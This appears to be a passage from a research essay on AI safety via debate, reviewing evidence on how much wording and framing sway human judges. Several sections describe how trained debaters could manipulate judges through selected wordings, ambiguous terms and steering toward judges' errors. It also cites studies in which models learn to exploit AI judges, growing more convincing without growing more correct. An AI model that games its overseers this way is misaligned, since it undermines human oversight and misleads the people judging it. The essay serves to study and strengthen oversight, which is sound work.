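The prediction interval included zero for 28 of the 30 variations. O'Keefe and Hoeken found little sign that results were more consistent for a particular audience or kind of message. When they specified one such condition, 90 of 93 intervals included zero, and when they specified two, 211 of 214 did. They had enough studies to examine single conditions for only half of the variations. Most of the conditions were easy to identify from a published report, and subtler ones might predict the effects better.

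One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence. The other was *disrupt-then-reframe*, a sales technique in which the seller says something odd, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to buy. Its average effect, compared with giving the reason alone, was the largest of the 30 variations (0.287), with a prediction interval from 0.225 to 0.347. The evidence comes from only 14 studies with an average of 79 people each, and persuading someone to buy something is different from persuading a judge that a claim is true. Still, the result counts against the view that a few words never matter much.

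### Many messages tested in the same way

The studies in a meta-analysis differ in their participants and methods as well as their messages, and all these differences widen the prediction interval. Researchers can better isolate the differences due to the messages by testing many messages in the same way.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They randomly assigned participants to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked how they would vote. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed tests of 617 video advertisements, which campaigns had run on a commercial platform with over 500,000 people for the 2018 and 2020 elections. The platform shared every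 experiment of this kind, whatever the result, so publication bias can't have inflated the estimates.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied written arguments, which are closer to what a debate judge reads. They had 24 now-outdated language models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. They then measured how much 25,982 people agreed with a policy after reading one message or none.

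The next table gives the average effect of a message, in percentage points, compared with seeing no relevant message. It also gives the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how much messages differ once chance is removed. The last column estimates the average difference between two randomly chosen messages as 1.13 standard deviations, which assumes that the effects follow a bell curve.

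| Messages | Average effect | Standard deviation | Typical gap between two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 presidential advertisements, Coppock and colleagues | 0.7 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2018 advertisements, Hewitt and colleagues | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2020 advertisements for lower offices, Hewitt and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential advertisements, Hewitt and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
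| AI-written policy messages, Hackenburg and colleagues | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The last column matters most here because an edit replaces one message with another rather than adding a new one. Exchanging one campaign advertisement for another typically moved vote choice by less than 2.5 points, even though two advertisements can have different pictures, speakers and arguments. Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that all their advertisements were equally effective. Editing a single sentence would presumably have less effect than replacing the whole advertisement.

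The written messages differed more. People may hold their views on a policy less firmly than their choice of president, and a debate judge who knows little about the question may be even easier to persuade. Some of the variation may also come from bad writing, since some of the smaller models produced incoherent or off-topic messages.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to changing only the presentation. In two experiments with about 3,700 people in total, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom, GPT-4 tried to persuade everyone outside the control groups. Some people read a general message and others read one tailored to them. The rest had a conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. One-sentence summaries of the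 arguments were much the same for all four approaches, although the full texts clearly differed.

Each approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the others. Argyle and colleagues had enough participants to detect differences of two points or more, so they could have missed smaller ones. But the approaches changed the presentation much more than swapping in a synonym would.

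### Why the effects are hard to predict

A debater could still benefit from small differences if they knew in advance which message would work best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the advertisements on features that academics and campaign staff consider important, such as anger, testimonials and new facts. Almost none of these features had a consistent effect across elections. "Pushy" advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 experiments, but this effect did not extend to vote choice.

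Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the language models on features of their messages, including length, readability, and emotional and moral language. The only significant predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were coherent and argued for the assigned position. With only 24 models to compare, they could easily have missed a weaker relationship.

Experience does not seem to help much in predicting which messages will persuade people. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues no better than members of the public did. Asking people which messages they find persuasive may not work either. In the research for *Short messages encouraging compliance with COVID-19 public health guidelines*, people rated 56 messages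 for persuasiveness, and the four with the highest ratings had minimal effects when researchers tested them.

Such results show that choosing a good message by judgment is hard. They are less reassuring about a debater who can try out many wordings and keep the best.

### What a small average can hide

An average near zero can conceal large effects in opposite directions. O'Keefe and Hoeken, for example, found that across 107 comparisons, messages that mention opposing arguments were on average neither more nor less persuasive than one-sided ones (*r* = −0.002). But the prediction interval ran from −0.277 to 0.273. If the effects follow a bell curve, the typical difference between the two versions was about 11 points in either direction.

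The large experiments suggest that effects of this size are unusual for political advertisements. In the 2020 presidential race, the average effect was 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, so hardly any advertisement would have an effect below zero or above 1.6 points.

Opposite effects on different people are harder to rule out. Coppock and colleagues found no large differences in advertisements' effects between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between people inside and outside the most contested states. Democrats did respond more to advertisements favouring their own party's candidates, but Republicans did not. Voelkel (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, likewise found that the effects of ten climate messages on 13,544 Americans varied little by party.

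These comparisons would miss any opposing reactions unrelated to party or place. Persuasion research is therefore much better evidence about how many judges a debater can expect to gain than about how often one judge's verdict would flip.

### Attitude scales and forced choices

Many persuasion studies ask for a rating, whereas a debate judge may have to pick a side. Suppose an edit lowers every judge's probability for a claim by three points. If the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 6% of judges will fall below 50% and change their verdict. The share of judges who accept the claim then drops by twice as many points as the average probability. If nearly every judge starts above 60%, almost no verdicts change.

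The effects that Hewitt and colleagues found varied somewhat with the measure but remained small. They asked people to rate their likelihood of voting for a candidate from 0 to 10. In the 2020 races for lower offices, the average effect of advertisements was 1.2 points when these ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 100. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives an average of 1.5 points when each rating was reduced to a vote for or against. Advertisements also affected how favourably people viewed a candidate slightly more than their rated likelihood of voting for that candidate.

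Messages can shift people's attitudes without changing choices that cost them money. Six of the ten messages in Voelkel's experiment shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. A debate verdict usually costs the judge nothing, so it is probably more like an attitude than a donation.

### The reply to the famous framing results

Persuasion researchers can answer some of the framing evidence with larger samples of messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken's average *r* for goal framing is 0.016, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.03, the same tiny effect that Dorison and colleagues found in 84 countries. This average excludes Piñon and Gambara's older estimate of 0.44 because O'Keefe and Hoeken could not obtain the individual results behind it.

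The disease problem needs a different answer, since its effect is large and replicates well. O'Keefe and Hoeken object to experiments that use a single pair of messages to represent a whole category. They compare this to testing whether men and women differ by studying one man and one woman. Their objection also applies to the disease problem, because Klein and colleagues gave the same text to all 36 of their samples. Their results show that the effect holds for many kinds of people, but don't show whether it holds for other texts.

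Famous examples of wording effects are also a biased sample. The contrast between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" became well known because it changes answers so much. In the same survey, shortening "the space exploration program" made almost no difference, a result few people have reason to remember.

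## The view that debaters will find the wordings that work

A debater trained to win would keep using the phrases that change the most verdicts, much as researchers remember the word "welfare" for its effect on survey answers. Some AI safety researchers therefore think the average effect of ordinary rewordings is the wrong guide to debate, since judges will mostly read wordings that training has kept because they won debates.

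### What training rewards

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the hope behind debate as the hypothesis that the argument a person finds most convincing will lead to a true and useful answer. Whether this holds depends on the judge. A debater can win by pointing out a judge's bias if the judge is willing to reconsider, but if the judge likes to hear the bias confirmed, a debater can win by confirming it, and the best strategy may be a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

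Irving and Askell therefore think that debate may amplify whatever the judge brings to it. It would then work only with judges above some level of ability, though they call this threshold just an intuition.

This can happen even if the debater doesn't intend to deceive. A system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people prefer. For example, it might learn to express policy arguments in coded racial language because people find them more convincing that way.

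Debate also needs debaters that can predict judges. A judge reads only one line of argument, and can trust it only because a skilled debater would have chosen a better line if there had been one. A debater that can predict how the judge will respond to a fact, such as news about a passport, can probably also predict something about how the judge will respond to wording, such as the word "only".

### Ambiguous words in debates between people

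Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters exploit wording in their physics debates. They could avoid a question by calling it ambiguous. If they spoke first, they could also set up a misleading way of thinking about the problem, then fill in the details with statements that were each true.

Ambiguous words caused more lasting trouble. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater offers two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can defend the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7, depending on which one the opponent challenges. Each list is correct on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. The judge never sees both lists, because the debate follows only one subclaim.

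An honest opponent could object to the word "between" here, but could not anticipate every ambiguous word in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano's team therefore added *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know what has happened since. If the copy and the opponent give different answers, the judge sees the contradiction. An argument that relies on an ambiguous word fails once someone exposes the shift in meaning, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither side can find the error.

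Cross-examination does not stop a debater from choosing the most appealing words, as long as the debater keeps the same meaning throughout. Someone also has to decide when two answers count as the same. "Dog" and "canine" usually do, but the difference could matter in some arguments.

### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

In a 2025 essay for UK AISI, Irving considered judges who make systematic errors. Suppose that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. He proposed a rule that tests whether an argument could survive errors of this kind:

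1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of all the questions people might face.
3. Whenever the debate would put one of these questions to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win only when some argument for her claim would still hold despite that many wrong answers. Bob's set would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to judge whether any given question belongs to it. Testing the copy on sample questions would show whether it puts too many questions in the set.

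In the discussion below the essay, one reader pointed out that a small fraction of all questions can include every question that matters to one debate. For example, questions about a town's water filter make up much less than 1% of the questions a person might be asked. If Bob chooses his set of questions after hearing the topic, he could replace every relevant answer, and Alice would lose even with an excellent argument.

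The essay raises a related problem with what the fraction measures. Suppose judges answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters influence which questions reach the judges and may concentrate on the other 1%. The judges would then be wrong almost every time, even though their abilities had not changed.

Rewording gives debaters another way to do this, because one question can have thousands of phrasings. If one phrasing in 100 misleads the judge and a debater can find it, the judge's low error rate on typical phrasings offers little protection. Researchers can at least see which questions trained debaters ask, and could estimate the judge's error rate on those questions by giving a sample of them to larger teams of experts with more time.

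### The arithmetic of choosing the best wording

Suppose the effects of possible rewordings follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A debater would then gain nothing on average from a random rewording, but a good deal from the best of many.

| Wordings to choose from | Expected gain from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
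| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 10,000 | 11.6 points |

The gain rises slowly with the number of wordings but in direct proportion to the standard deviation. The AI-written policy messages that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, but those were entirely different messages, and rewordings of one message would presumably vary less. If the standard deviation were 0.3 points, as it was for advertisements in the 2020 presidential race, the best of 100 wordings would gain less than one point. The table also assumes a bell curve. If a few rare phrases had very large effects, searching would gain more than the table shows.

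The figures in the table also depend on the debater being able to tell which wording is best. Suppose it tests each of 100 wordings on 100 undecided judges. Chance alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of 5 points, which is more than the real differences. The wording with the highest score would appear to gain about 15 points but would really gain 3.9. With 1,000 judges per wording, the real gain would be 6.7 points, but the test would require 100,000 verdicts for a single argument.

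If a debater picks the wording it predicts will work best out of 100, the expected gain is 7.5 points multiplied by the correlation between its predictions and the true effects. If the correlation is 0.2, the gain is 1.5 points. Campaign professionals predict the effects of messages no better than the public does, so the correlation may be low for people.

A trained debater has two advantages over a campaign professional. It can learn from verdicts on thousands of different arguments, so a phrase that helps a little in many debates will eventually stand out. But persuasion researchers have found very few features that help so consistently. The debater may also train against a model that predicts human verdicts, which can score thousands of wordings with little effort. Some wordings would score well only because of flaws in the model and have no effect on people, but training would still reward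 them.

The opponent can also search for wordings that work. If both sides choose from 100 wordings, their gains cancel on average. A liar might have more options, since an honest debater has to stay close to the facts. If the liar could choose from 10,000 wordings and the honest debater from 100, the liar would have an advantage of about 4 points, provided the honest debater could not expose any of the extra wordings as false.

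### Four styles of argument in detective stories

The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing this view with human judges. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both described the facts, made an argument and gave a rebuttal.

A model rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, producing two versions of each style for each side in each story. With one unaltered debate per story, that made 68 debates. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit.

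| Style | What the rewritten speeches do | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Add a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keep returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Describe ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Use a faulty form of reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

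The combined shift of 8.6 points was statistically significant, but the shifts for individual styles were not, because only 72 to 76 people judged debates in each style. The differences between the styles could also easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which style a debater should use.

The rewriting favoured the true side as often as the false side, so the shift was not towards error. It would lead to more errors if only dishonest debaters used these styles.

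The first speaker won 70.8% of the verdicts in the unaltered debates, 66.9% when the first speaker's speeches were rewritten, and 49.7% when the second speaker's were. The combined figure of 8.6 points is half the gap between the last two percentages. Compared with the unaltered debates, rewriting helped the second speaker by 21 points and did not help the first speaker. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance.

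Few judges recognised the rewriting. After giving a verdict, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed biased reasoning, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side, and 11% also identified the style. Judges who named the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased after deciding against it.

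The longer speeches may have worked because they added a reason, rather than because of their length. In a story about a stolen necklace, the extra reason for suspecting the colonel, who is innocent, appears to have been his baggy suit with large pockets. One judge who read the longer version said those pockets made the side accusing him more persuasive.

Liu and colleagues had screened the rewrites on AI judges, so the result is a poor estimate of a typical rewrite's effect. It is more relevant to a debater that searches for effective wordings, although a trained debater could search much harder. The debaters in the experiment followed instructions to use each style, so the results don't show whether training would produce the same styles.

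### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. When the accuser of the real culprit spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when that accuser spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories where the truthful side spoke first and two others where it spoke second. The first two may have been easier. The published questionnaire and one judge's comments indicate which stories these were.

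One way to check is to look at the verdicts of readers who saw no debate. Visitors to the website that published the stories had voted on which suspects were guilty. The table gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for the two suspects in the debate. It also gives the share of judges who chose the culprit, among those who explained their verdicts in writing.

| Story | Truthful side spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Judges who chose the culprit |
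|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% |

The four stories form two pairs that readers found about equally difficult. In both pairs, judges did much better when the truthful side spoke first, which makes it less likely that the stories alone explain the difference. But there were only four stories, and the debaters chose which facts to present, so a debate could be harder than the story behind it.

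An advantage for the first speaker would fit the survey finding that people who read a list favour the answers at the top. But earlier work found that judges can favour a second speaker who has already seen the first speaker's argument, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously. They also showed the arguments in both orders, which stops order from favouring the truth or the lie on average, though order can still decide an individual verdict.

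### Debates that made judges more accurate

Judges can be open to manipulation and still benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% in another group, who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong statement half the time.

The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply that it had about 92 people, so its true final accuracy could plausibly be from about 47% to 68%. The result is good evidence that these debates helped, but weaker evidence that people who read them do better than guessing.

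Combining verdicts raised accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues put judges into small groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing once they had read the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. They recruited as judges 34 people who accepted mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges could question the debaters, two copies of the now outdated GPT-4o. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 sessions with a single adviser, which was again wrong half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

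In the single-adviser sessions, one-sided persuasion worked more often when the adviser argued for the truth, but it often worked for false answers too. Judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the adviser argued against it. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the correct one, the adviser persuaded them 75% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges changed their answers about 26% of the time with debates. Since the net gain in accuracy was 7 points, 16–17% of verdicts must have moved to the correct answer and nearly 10% away from it.

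These gains are similar in size to the effect of rewriting speeches. If a liar gained 8.6 points from style and an honest opponent gained nothing, this would cancel about half of the improvement measured by Carro and colleagues and all of that measured by Rahman and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because judges had much less to go on in the detective debates. Only 51% named the real culprit after reading the unaltered debates, so their verdicts may have been easier to change.

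Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used scientific questions, than in the detective experiment. Among people who had read a debate on a scientific question, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. In the detective experiment, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Discarding hesitant verdicts would have helped with the scientific questions but not with the detective stories.

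### Whether more persuasive debaters mislead more

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained their debaters to win. Both groups showed that debate can help when nobody has searched for ways to exploit the judge, which is consistent with the selection argument.

The best evidence against the argument comes from work by Khan and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, in which optimising debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. This makes sense if the most persuasive arguments for a true answer are more persuasive than those for a false one. Optimising would then help both sides, but it would help the honest side more.

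Training against AI judges has had mixed results. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that models trained by self-play learn to exploit an AI judge that has no reference answer, and their answers become more convincing without becoming more correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found the same problem on mathematics tasks when a single model trained on an AI judge's rewards, but adding an opponent reduced it. Carro and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Human judges may not share these weaknesses and may have others.

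AI systems are persuasive enough for the question to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and 56 elite competitive debaters each tried to change people's views on policy in one-to-one text conversations, with no opponent to answer them. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

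This advantage did not seem to come from clever phrasing. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did, and differences in such language did not explain their advantage. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold their judges' attention, a limit that would also reduce the advantage of writing more.

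## Which changes to an argument count as small

The five views disagree partly because they concern different kinds of change. Debate theorists mean a small change in how likely a subclaim is to be true. Framing psychologists mean a new description of the same facts, however many words it takes, and persuasion researchers often replace a whole message. Comparing their evidence requires a way to measure the size of an edit.

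### Five ways to measure an edit

None of the three edits to the filter argument reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a fourth does so by changing "judged it reliable" to "judged it not reliable". The table gives five measures for each of the four edits.

| Edit | Characters (words) changed | Distance between embeddings | Does each version entail the other? | Reader's rating of equivalence, 0 to 5 | Probability of the subclaim |
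|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 7 (1) | Small | Yes | 5 | 80% → 70% |
| Reversed description | 11 (4) | Larger | Yes, if the numbers are exact | 4 | 85% → 80% |
| Weaker quantity | 3 (1) | Small | Only from "most" to "some" | 3 | 80% → 95% |
| Negation | 4 (1) | Small | No | 2 | 80% → 10% |

The counts are exact. The ratings and probabilities are those of one imaginary reader, and the embedding distances are guesses based on studies of similar edits.

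Counting characters or words is easy but is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. The synonym changes more characters than the negation does, but it barely changes the meaning, while the negation reverses it. Two sentences can also mean the same thing without sharing any words, as in Wahle's (2025) example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*.

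This mismatch between how many words change and how much the meaning changes is common, because people usually reverse a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, but only 0.06 between an instruction and a faithful restatement, so the reversal was the smaller edit by this measure.

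An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine embedding models, the original was more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase, and in the ninth it was equally similar to both. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reported a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well". Adding a negation to one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

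Some software uses such scores to check that a rewritten text has kept its meaning. Frias tested one check meant to flag rewrites that altered an instruction. It flagged none of 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Its scores were least informative about weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and about changed quantities, which are similar to replacing "most" with "some".

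Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score about 79% to 90% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of each kind, but it suggests that embeddings are most useful for comparing edits that change about the same number of words.

Entailment comes closer than a count of changed words to what people mean by "the same argument". One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two sentences are equivalent if each entails the other. If most of the engineers judged the filter reliable, then some did, but the reverse doesn't follow. Checking for equivalence therefore distinguishes replacing "most" with "some" from replacing a word with a synonym, even though each changes only one word.

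The result depends on how strictly researchers apply the test. In *BALAR* (2026), a language model grades answers by checking entailment in both directions, and an answer passes if at least one direction holds and neither is a contradiction. This rule is reasonable for grading an answer that leaves out a minor detail, but it would treat "some of the engineers" as equivalent to "most of the engineers".

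Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are usually interchangeable, but, as Wahle points out, a person who dislikes chihuahuas may love dogs. The reversed description of the filter trial is equivalent to the original only if the numbers are exact. If "90 of 100 homes" means at least 90, the water failed to stay clean in at most 10, but "10 of 100 homes" read the same way would mean at least 10. Even when two wordings are exactly equivalent, a listener may infer different things from the speaker's choice of words.

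Another option is to ask readers how similar two texts are. On one common scale, 5 means completely equivalent, 4 means that only unimportant details differ, and 3 means that some important information differs or is missing. Lower ratings are for texts that share only some details or a topic. Cao notes that the scale mostly reflects topic, so it is unclear where a negated sentence belongs. The imaginary reader in the table rates the negation only one point below the weaker quantity, because the negated sentence still shares most details with the original.

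Readers can also be stricter than an experimenter expects. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a quiz question that asked for two terms used to describe weather. A rewording changed the answer "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators thought the new answer was correct but that it didn't keep exactly the original meaning, because the question had asked for terms.

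The change in the probability that a judge gives to each subclaim is the measure that best fits the theory of debate. It reflects associations and hints that the other measures miss, so it can show an effect of the synonym even though the two sentences are equivalent. However, researchers can obtain it only by asking people, and it varies between judges. It can also mislead when an edit changes the subclaim itself. For example, replacing "most" with "some" raises the probability but weakens the argument.

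Entailment and readers' ratings can show which edits count as rewordings, and a word count can describe how much of the text changed. The change in probability is better treated as a result of the experiment, because an experimenter who kept only the edits with little effect on judges would learn little about how much wording matters.

### How researchers produce and check rewordings

Most recent studies of rewording test AI models, but their methods of producing texts would also work in studies of human judges. Typically, a language model writes the rewordings, then people or other models reject the bad ones.

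*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to make one type of change to a text at a time: changing prepositions, replacing words with synonyms, switching between active and passive, making the text more formal, or putting it into African American English. Human annotators checked 4,452 of the results, judging whether each made only the requested change, kept the same meaning, and sounded natural.

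Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, started from 239 policy statements and made four types of grammatical change that preserve meaning. One type turned "request a vaccination certificate" into "make a request for a vaccination certificate". They also used two types that reverse the meaning, such as changing "able" to "unable", to check that the models they tested responded to a statement's meaning.

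Other researchers allow any rewording that keeps the content. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded 285 short dilemmas, such as whether to first move a dog in a waterproof coat or a watercolour painting out of the rain. Two AI models independently checked that each new version kept the meaning and the details of the task, read naturally and changed the wording. The researchers excluded any version that either model judged to fail one of these checks.

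| Type of rewording | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Any rewording, Li, Chen and colleagues | 8% |
| "It is the certificate that …", Huang and colleagues | 1% |
| Active to passive, Huang and colleagues | 19% |
| "Make a request for" instead of "request", Huang and colleagues | 49% |
| Synonyms written by DeepSeek, Chataigner and colleagues | 38% |
| Between active and passive, Chataigner and colleagues | 61–67% |

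Not every failure changed the meaning. Some of the policy statements have no passive version, and many verbs have no matching noun. More than half of the errors in the last row arose because the model did not follow its instructions, for example by also replacing words with synonyms.

The annotators agreed least about synonyms. Chataigner and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 and 0.92 for the two models' preposition changes, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for their synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, and two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English. Automatic filters were not a good substitute for the annotators, who had approved only 67% of the synonym rewordings that passed the filters.

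The share of rewordings rejected depends on how strict the check is and how good the rewordings are. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), human annotators approved 97.3% of 328 reworded instructions. An AI judge in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) accepted between 39% and 87%, depending on the material, and a second AI judge would have accepted many of the rest. Researchers can also repair a rewording instead of rejecting it. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), two people checked 100 sentences in each language, judging meaning and naturalness separately. If only one person objected, the researchers adopted that person's correction.

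Long texts are closer to what a debate judge reads. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that an AI judge considered 92% to 98% of reworded chains of reasoning equivalent to the originals. Any judge could more easily miss one changed word in a long argument than in a single sentence.

Because no check is perfect, it helps to see whether a result holds under a stricter one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applied increasingly strict filters to its rewordings and found that AI models still gave inconsistent answers, so bad rewordings were unlikely to explain the inconsistency. An experiment with human judges could use the same approach.

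Even approved rewordings may differ from the original in ways that affect people. Li, Chen and colleagues accepted one that mentions the watercolour before the dog, whereas the original mentions the dog first. Huang and colleagues classed the change to "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" as preserving meaning, but the new wording could suggest that organisers should not be able to request anything else.

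Experimenters can also deliberately make small edits that change the meaning, to test whether judges notice. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) selected 80 passages in which a small change to a word about possibility, frequency or quantity clearly altered what a sentence asserted. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that change meaning, such as swapping the subject and object of a verb or attaching an adjective to a different noun.

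### A chain of small edits

Edits that seem harmless one at a time can add up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models told to keep the full meaning repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles. The texts became less and less similar to the originals, and the decline was steepest when three different models took part. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, similarity to the original changed little after the first rewording for most models. Both studies used automatic similarity scores, which are weak evidence about meaning.

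Some small edits must change how many judges accept an argument. Suppose someone changes the number of homes with clean water in the filter argument from 90 to 89, then to 88, and so on down to 10. If 90% of judges accept the original argument and 10% accept the last version, the 80 edits together lower acceptance by 80 percentage points, so at least one of them must lower it by a point or more.

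In general, let *p*₀ be the share of judges who accept the original, and *p*ₙ the share after *n* edits. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step:

*p*₀ − *p*ₙ = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + … + (*p*ₙ₋₁ − *p*ₙ)

If *n* edits together lower acceptance from 90% to 10%, at least one of them must lower it by 80/*n* percentage points or more, because the largest drop is at least as big as the average. With 20 edits, that is at least 4 points.

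If a judge accepts the first version and rejects the last, a yes-or-no verdict must flip at some step, however many steps there are. For example, a judge who wants clean water in at least three quarters of homes will accept the filter at 75 homes and reject it at 74. This is sensible, so a rule that small edits must never change a verdict would be too strict.

The argument doesn't apply to edits that preserve the meaning exactly, because the first version is then equivalent to the last, and a judge could consistently treat them all alike. But edits that are only nearly equivalent can add up to a real change. For example, twenty edits that each remove an unimportant detail may together remove something important.

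A more sensible condition would limit how far an edit can move a probability, or require the verdict to stay the same only for claims well away from the borderline. Suppose no edit moves a judge's probability by more than two points. A judge who starts at 90% will still favour the claim after 19 edits, while a judge who starts at 51% may change sides after one. However, a debater can make more than 19 edits at once, even in a 200-word speech.

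### From wording to subclaims

Under the stability condition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, errors in the subclaims can grow by a factor of at most ρ when they carry over to the main claim. This also limits the effect of a rewording if we know how often judges are wrong under each version.

If a judge gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε under either of two wordings of the same argument, then the judge's verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε under either wording. When the main claim is true, the judge accepts it with probability between 1 − ρε and 1 under each wording, so the two probabilities differ by at most ρε. The same reasoning applies to rejecting a false claim.

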